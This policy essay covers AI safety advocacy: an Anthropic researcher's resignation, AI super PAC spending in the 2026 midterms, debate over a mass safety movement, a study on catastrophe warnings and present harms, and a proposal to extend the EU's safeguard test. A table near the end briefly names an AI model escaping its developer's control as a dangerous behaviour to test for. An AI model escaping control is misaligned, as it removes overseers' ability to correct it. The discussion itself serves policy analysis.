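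A warning from an insider had a more visible effect. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that the race to build self-improving models might lead to human extinction. LaCasse reports that, according to people close to the Senate talks, his resignation largely motivated the bill that Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune were negotiating. A warning can apparently get catastrophic risk onto the Senate's agenda before anyone has died, though the Hugging Face break-in seven weeks earlier probably made senators more willing to believe Coxon.

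Both sides also tried to influence the November 2026 midterm elections through super PACs, American campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums. Leading the Future, which got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors, opposed strict regulation. Public First supported it. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act. Bores lost, but he said the spending had drawn attention to AI.

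AI groups were more cautious in the general election. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that by late October only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most of the Republicans these groups backed lost, as did their biggest bet, in South Carolina. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, put the combined spending of AI and cryptocurrency groups at $250 million and found that most of their spending on competitive races went to losing candidates.

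Public First called the result a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so many of those Republicans would probably have lost regardless of their views on AI. The elections are stronger evidence that AI money can't reliably buy a seat than that voters reward candidates who promise to prevent a catastrophe. To enact a law, the new Congress will need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

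Leicht, the most persistent critic of this strategy, argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that useful rules keep changing with the technology, whereas a mass movement needs simple, stable demands. He expects such a movement to attract people whose main concern is jobs, the environment or big companies, and who would probably take it over. He also warns that opponents could dismiss genuine public support as manufactured by wealthy safety funders. He later criticised a bill by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as so poorly designed that even potential supporters could defend it only as a way to "send a message".

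Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field may only get what it wants by broadening its base of supporters. A decade of expert advice has not produced a ban on any dangerous capability, and the two American bills that came closest failed when governors heard more from companies than from voters. But Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports doubts that screenwriters, opponents of data centres and researchers who worry about superintelligence could agree on a goal.

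Leicht's own example suggests that public pressure is more useful for stopping a bad bill, or for demanding something as simple as a shutdown duty, than for working out a threshold for biological risk. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws after a coalition of artists, populists and safety campaigners objected. The coalition's members disagreed about nearly everything else, but they didn't have to agree on a replacement.

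### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi found that warnings about extinction did not make people less worried about AI's present harms. This may reassure advocates who fear that talking about extinction harms campaigns against deepfakes or biased software. The researchers ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, publishing their plans before collecting data to make it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then rated how worried they were about various risks.

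In every experiment, participants worried much more about present harms such as bias and misinformation than about existential risk. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that Hoes was hardly biased in favour of existential-risk campaigners, since she dismissed existential risk as "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results.

Reading a few headlines is very different from seeing years of news coverage, and people's stated concern may not affect how they vote or donate. The study does not seem to have been replicated yet. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review published in September, accepts the study as evidence against the idea that talk of existential risk distracts individual readers from documented harms. It leaves open whether such talk affects research funding, the choice of experts or the attention of regulators. People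 who believe it does mainly cite influential governance agendas that leave documented harms in the background, and nobody can run an experiment on those agendas.

Critics also argue that talk of existential risk creates hype and investment, which distract from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for the timing, which is that ChatGPT increased both investment in AI and fear of it.

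Hoes and Gilardi tested only whether news about AI catastrophe makes people less concerned about present harms. Advocates considering joining a deepfake campaign need to know whether news about present harms makes people less concerned about catastrophe, or makes legislators feel they have done enough. A similar experiment could answer the first question cheaply. For the second, researchers could compare the later votes of legislators who sponsored a deepfake law with those of similar colleagues who did not.

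### Extending the EU's safeguard test

The EU's nudification ban requires companies to take adequate precautions against foreseeable forbidden images. A legislature could apply the same test to other harms, such as instructions for making a biological weapon. None has yet passed such an extension, but Miotti and Wasil's proposed "reasonable steps" standard would have worked in much the same way for all kinds of deepfakes, and SB 1047 had a similar standard for frontier models.

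Extending the test would answer Newsom's objection to the size threshold in SB 1047. The EU's test has no such threshold, so it would apply to a small, specialised biology model as well. It also concerns what a system does when someone uses it, which an inspector can observe, and not only a forecast of how likely a disaster is. Some dangerous outputs would suit the test better than others:

| Output | Existing law to build on | How an inspector could check | Main cost of a strict rule |
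|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement of suicide | Britain's offence of encouraging suicide | Hold long conversations while posing as a vulnerable user | Chatbots might refuse to talk to people who need support |
| Code for attacking computer systems | The EU's 2013 directive on such attacks | Ask for an attack on a test network | Security teams would lose a tool for finding weaknesses |
| Instructions for a biological weapon | The Biological Weapons Convention | Compare what novices achieve with and without the system | Vaccine researchers might lose access to useful answers |
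| Escape from the developer's control | None | Observe the model in simulated environments | Tests could delay harmless models |

Encouragement of suicide fits best on a list of prohibited uses. Researchers have already tested ChatGPT for it, and companies can compare their safeguards with those of competitors. Escape from control fits worst, because it is something a system does, not material a user requests.

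Biological weapons are a harder case because the acceptable failure rate is much lower. If 10,000 people a year asked a system for dangerous instructions and its filters stopped 99 per cent of them, a hundred would still get an answer. Most would lack the skill or the laboratory to use it, but one success could be catastrophic. Legislators would have to require much stricter protection than the EU did for images, or several independent safeguards, such as filters, identity checks for biologists and screening of DNA orders.

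A new ban would go beyond the EU's existing requirement that the largest models reduce systemic risks. That requirement applies only to models above a certain threshold and carries lower fines than the Article 5 bans, so the extension would mainly affect smaller systems and raise the penalty for the largest ones.

Overbroad rules on speech are a greater danger. A government could list misinformation or extremism as dangerous outputs, and companies facing very large fines would then block lawful political speech to be safe. New York's ban on chatbots that flatter children shows how quickly a list can come to include undefined terms. Advocates would have to insist on a short, closed list of outputs, each defined by existing criminal law or a treaty, with exceptions for research and journalism. US courts might still strike down a rule against giving instructions that anyone can find in a library,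 so the law would have to cover only help that goes beyond publicly available information, as SB 1047 did.

The strategy has the best chance where inspectors can run the test cheaply and at least one company already meets the standard. The EU's first enforcement cases against image generators will show whether authorities can decide what "reasonable and adequate" means. Advocates who want to extend the test could give regulators evidence for those cases, even though the cases concern nude images rather than weapons.
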